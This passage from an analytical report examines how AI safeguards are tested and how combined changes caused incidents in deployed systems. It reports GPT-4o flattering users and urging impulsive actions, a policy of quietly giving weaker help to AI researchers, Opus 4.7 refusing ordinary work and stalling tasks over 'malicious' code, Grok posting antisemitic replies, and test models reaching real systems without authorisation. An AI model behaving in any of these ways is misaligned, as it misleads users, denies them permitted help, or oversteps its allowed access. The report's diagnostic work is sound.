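Users should also be able to tell when a safeguard has affected their answer. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes a policy under which Fable 5 would, without telling the user, give less effective help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and made the safeguard visible. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company agreed to notify people when it rejects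 or downgrades a request over national security concerns. An A/B test can include such notices without revealing which group a user is in. Some users will reword their requests after seeing a notice, but they would also do so after a full release.

The team should decide before the test what would make it stop. For severe harms, one confirmed leak that the old setting would have prevented may be enough. For milder harms, the team can use the betting method described earlier. If the groups are the same size and there is no real difference between the settings, each leak is equally likely to come from either group. The team bets that leaks are twice as likely under the looser setting, so it multiplies its stake by 4/3 for each leak in that group and by 2/3 for each leak in the other. If every leak comes from the looser group, the stake passes 20 at the eleventh leak. A team more worried about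 harm could stop when the stake reaches 5, which would take only six such leaks, but it would have to accept up to a 20% chance of abandoning a harmless change. Both rules require reviewers to label suspected leaks quickly, because the looser setting stays live while they decide.

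## Incident reports from deployed AI systems

Planned tests miss some faults, which the company discovers only after launch, through complaints or its own logs. Reports of these incidents describe real products and traffic, including combinations of changes that nobody thought to test. They rarely include the measurements needed to prove which combination caused the fault.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

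In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made GPT-4o, then one of its main models, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI treats such behaviour as a safety concern, partly because many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI often tests many small training changes independently, combines them in one model, and then evaluates that model for launch. One update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

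This can happen even if the rewards are simply added together. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 10 points below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 4 points. The flattering reply is 6 points behind with one change and 2 points behind with two, but 2 points ahead with all three. Training therefore discourages flattery until the third change is added. A team that only tests each change separately against the old model could miss the problem even if it measures sycophancy.

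OpenAI tested the combined model offline and in an A/B test, and the results looked good, but the company had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. The A/B test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, all of which can improve when a model flatters people. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

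A sycophancy test of the finished model could have caught the problem without any data on the separate changes, although it wouldn't have shown which one to remove. Testing the changes in combination would not have made up for the lack of a sycophancy measure. In a factorial experiment scored by thumbs-up ratings, all the changes might well have looked like improvements.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published no results for models trained with only some of the changes, so the new feedback signal may have caused most of the sycophancy by itself. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

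### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic explained why users of Claude Code, its programming tool, had been complaining for weeks about worse results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes:

| Change | In place | Models affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Seemed less intelligent |
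| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetful and repetitive |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

According to these dates, only the first two changes overlapped. But each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

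A fault that affects a small part of the traffic is hard to see in an overall average. Suppose users complain about 2% of sessions, and a bug raises this to 6% for sessions that have been idle, which are one in 20. The overall rate rises only to 2.2%, and a team would need about 81,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. It is difficult to know which sessions to examine, but a team that looked only at idle ones would need about 370 per group, which it could find in about 7,400 sessions of overall traffic.

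The bug was in the second change. Anthropic meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the software kept clearing it on every later turn. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One was an internal test of message queuing. The other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

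Anthropic's system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task required more. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal tests. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits.

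A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model solves about 70% of 500 programming tasks, a difference of 3 percentage points between two independent runs is only about one standard error. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models dropped, but Anthropic found the drop in only one of several evaluations.

Anthropic wrote that the limits hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing the limits from the current prompt was the right test for deciding whether to keep them. To show that the other changes had made the limits harmful, Anthropic would also need to add the limits to the older prompt and see whether quality still fell. Litvak's experiments with pairs of prompts suggest that such an interaction is plausible, but it is unproven because Anthropic did not publish this comparison.

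This incident concerned code quality, not safety, but a safeguard team has the same diagnostic problem. If leaks rise while the company is changing a filter, a prompt and a model for different groups of users, the team can't identify the cause from the overall leak rate. It may also get fewer user reports of leaks. Programmers complained about bad code, and people complain about false refusals, but an attacker who gets a harmful answer has no reason to report it.

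### Old instructions in Grok

In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to disable its chatbot Grok on the social network X after it posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to separate code that fed into Grok brought back a set of discontinued instructions late on July 7. The update was live for 16 hours.

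xAI ran several ablations and other experiments to find the instructions responsible, and identified three lines. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply like a human, keep the conversation engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said. According to the thread that Willison (2025) reproduces, the lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a conversation.

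The effect of these instructions depended on the posts the system was replying to. An instruction to match the tone of a post may do no harm in a conversation about football, but in a thread of extremist posts it can produce another extremist post. A test set of polite questions could have missed this, even with the discontinued instructions in place.

The failure also began outside the prompt-editing process. If a company evaluates its system prompt only when someone edits it, a code update that inserts old text may not trigger an evaluation. A more direct safeguard is to compare the full text that reaches the model with the approved version and stop the release if they differ.

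### Removing lines one at a time

xAI and Anthropic both used ablation to find the lines that caused trouble. Removing one line at a time works well when each line does its own share of the harm, but it can mislead when lines are redundant or act together. The next table gives hypothetical numbers of harmful replies per 1,000 for a prompt with two suspect lines, A and B.

| How the harm arises | Both lines | Only A | Only B | Neither |
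|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each line adds some harm | 42 | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Either line is enough | 42 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| The harm requires both lines | 42 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The two lines together account for 40 harmful replies in every row. If either line alone can cause the harm, removing only A or only B prevents just two of them. A team that tests single removals would probably conclude that neither line was the cause and look elsewhere. If the harm requires both lines, removing either one prevents 39, so each line seems to be responsible for nearly all the harm. Deleting one is enough in this case, but the team may delete both and lose a useful instruction.

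Testing a prompt line by adding it to a clean prompt can overstate how much removing it would help. When either of two lines is enough to cause harmful replies, adding line A to a clean prompt causes 38 of them, but removing it from the full prompt prevents only two. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model showed the same pattern with false refusals, adding many to an unprotected model but hardly any to the full stack of safeguards.

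Testing every pair of lines is impractical for long prompts, because a prompt with 30 lines has 435 pairs. A fractional factorial design could estimate the main effects of all 30 lines from 64 versions of the prompt without confusing them with two-way interactions. In the table, A's main effect is 20 harmful replies in every row, so a team using this design would suspect A and B in all three cases. The team could then test the four combinations of those two lines to find out how the harm arises.

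However, each of those 64 versions would lack half of the prompt's lines, and some might make little sense. Their average results may also be a poor guide to the effects of small edits to the full prompt. For a fault as serious as Grok's, a team should first restore the last prompt known to be safe, then run these experiments offline.

xAI described its ablations only in general terms, so it may have tested lines in groups as well as singly. It published no separate results for the three lines, and readers can't tell whether any one of them would have been enough to cause the harm.

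### A new model, prompt and filter in the same release

The release of Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 shows how quickly the possible causes of a false refusal can multiply. Anthropic added the length limits to Claude Code on the same day. It also described the new model as substantially better at following instructions, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* explains that the model takes literally some instructions that earlier models interpreted loosely or skipped. Users therefore needed to retune their prompts.

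Complaints about false refusals soon followed. SC Media (2026) reports that users blamed an updated filter for blocking ordinary software development, structural biology and cybersecurity teaching materials. Claude Code users filed more than 30 such complaints in April. That is enough to prompt an investigation, but not to calculate a false-refusal rate, because the number of harmless requests is unknown.

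Bolt, an AI service for building software, warned that Opus 4.7 sometimes commented on whether normal code was "malicious" or "benign", and could then pause or fail to finish a task. It advised affected customers to switch to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet, which suggests the problem depended on the model. The cause may have been a standing instruction to check for malware, which older models had ignored or followed without comment. This is a guess, because Bolt called the problem a formatting issue and did not mention such an instruction.

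A safety instruction that worked with an old model could cause false refusals with a new one, even if nobody edited it. A team can tell this effect apart from the effect of a new filter by sending the same harmless requests through the old and new models, each with the old and new filters. If refusals rise with the new model under both filters, the team should examine the prompt next.

A rollback can restore service without showing what caused the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI updated the prompt for Guardian, an automatic reviewer that checks actions by its programming agent Codex, and reversed the update four days later. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes the release note, in which OpenAI mentions "a prompting regression" and says it restored the reviewer's previous policy, request format and tool behaviour. Because OpenAI restored all three together, users can't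 tell from the rollback whether the new policy would have worked with the old request format.

### Protections that were missing together

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 involved protections that were absent at the same time, rather than two retuned safeguards that clashed.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports the largest case. A software flag meant only for internal use switched off the blocking filters on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude, as well as the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to reviewers. About 50,000 people had access, and the fault lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

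Companies keep logs partly to find what their filters miss. The shared flag defeated that purpose because both protections failed wherever it was set. Testing each protection separately would not reveal this dependence if the tests ran without the flag.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or attack tests. Staff read those 62, along with 30 transcripts from the attack tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 recognised most of the harmful conversations. Anthropic concluded that other, similar faults had become more likely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the disclosure, Zvi (2026) was less troubled by the mistake alone than by how long such mistakes last and how many conversations they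 affect.

The other case arose in tests of hacking ability, not in a live product. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes models that gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had deliberately run them without their cybersecurity safeguards, and an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In a fuller review, Anthropic counted four such incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner.

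Running a model without safeguards can be reasonable when it can't reach anything outside the test, but not once a change to the network setting gives it internet access. A team could have the software check for internet access before letting anyone switch the safeguards off.

### Failures without a denominator

Companies choose which incidents to explain and how much to publish. They have little reason to report combinations of changes that worked, or harmful ones that nobody noticed, so public reports can't show how often combined changes fail. Five public failures among 1,000 combined changes could mean that 1% failed and companies reported half of the failures, or that 10% failed and companies reported one in 20. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but one well-known rollback doesn't give a failure rate even for those, since less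 visible problems may have gone unreported.

A company's explanation of an incident can also favour its own interests, since it may be less embarrassing to blame an unexpected combination of good changes than one bad decision. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that some users doubted Anthropic's claim that it cleared old reasoning to reduce delays, and suspected that it wanted to cut costs. One user said that the length limits were still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal.

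Outside evidence can help, but it has weaknesses too. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that these symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, but they don't distinguish the effects of the lower reasoning effort from those of the bug. A comparison over time can also reflect changes in the tasks users bring.

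### What the companies changed

After these incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic added checks at different points in the release process.

| Remedy | Company | Problem it could catch | Problem it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad evaluations on each model for every prompt change | Anthropic | Length limits that passed narrower tests | Behaviour that no evaluation measures |
| Ablation of each prompt line | Anthropic | A line that does harm by itself | Redundant lines |
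| Soak periods and gradual rollouts | Anthropic | Faults that take time to appear | Rare harms, or harms that raise user ratings |
| More staff on the public version | Anthropic | Bugs hidden by internal experiments | Situations that staff rarely encounter |
| Blocking a launch on testers' judgement | OpenAI | Sycophancy despite good metrics | Problems that testers don't notice |
| Early trials with volunteers | OpenAI | Odd behaviour in everyday use | Harms that volunteers like or don't report |

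xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the system and published Grok's new system prompt. Publication lets outsiders examine the instructions, but it would not expose a repeat of the July fault if the published copy differed from the text that the software actually sent to the model.

Anthropic's per-model evaluations address interactions most directly, because they test each prompt change on several models. The company also told its developers to apply instructions written for one model only to that model. It had written the length limits because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but they also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Restricting them to Opus 4.7 would have protected users of the older models, but not users of Opus 4.7.

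A soak period keeps a change in limited use for a while before a wider release. One would probably have helped with the bug in idle sessions, since staff on the public version would have had time to return to old work and notice that Claude was forgetting things. It would have helped less with the length limits, which had already passed weeks of testing on evaluations that were too narrow.

A slower rollout of the GPT-4o update would have exposed fewer users to it. OpenAI released the update to all users over two days, and within another two days it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. If only 5% of users had received the update by then, their complaints would probably still have been enough to reveal the problem, because ChatGPT is so widely used.

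Longer trials also make overlaps more common. If a team starts a new prompt change every week and leaves each in limited use for two weeks, two changes are normally on trial at once. Evaluating each only against the current prompt would leave the combination untested, as OpenAI's separate tests did. The team should also evaluate a prompt with both changes before releasing the second, because users will get that prompt.
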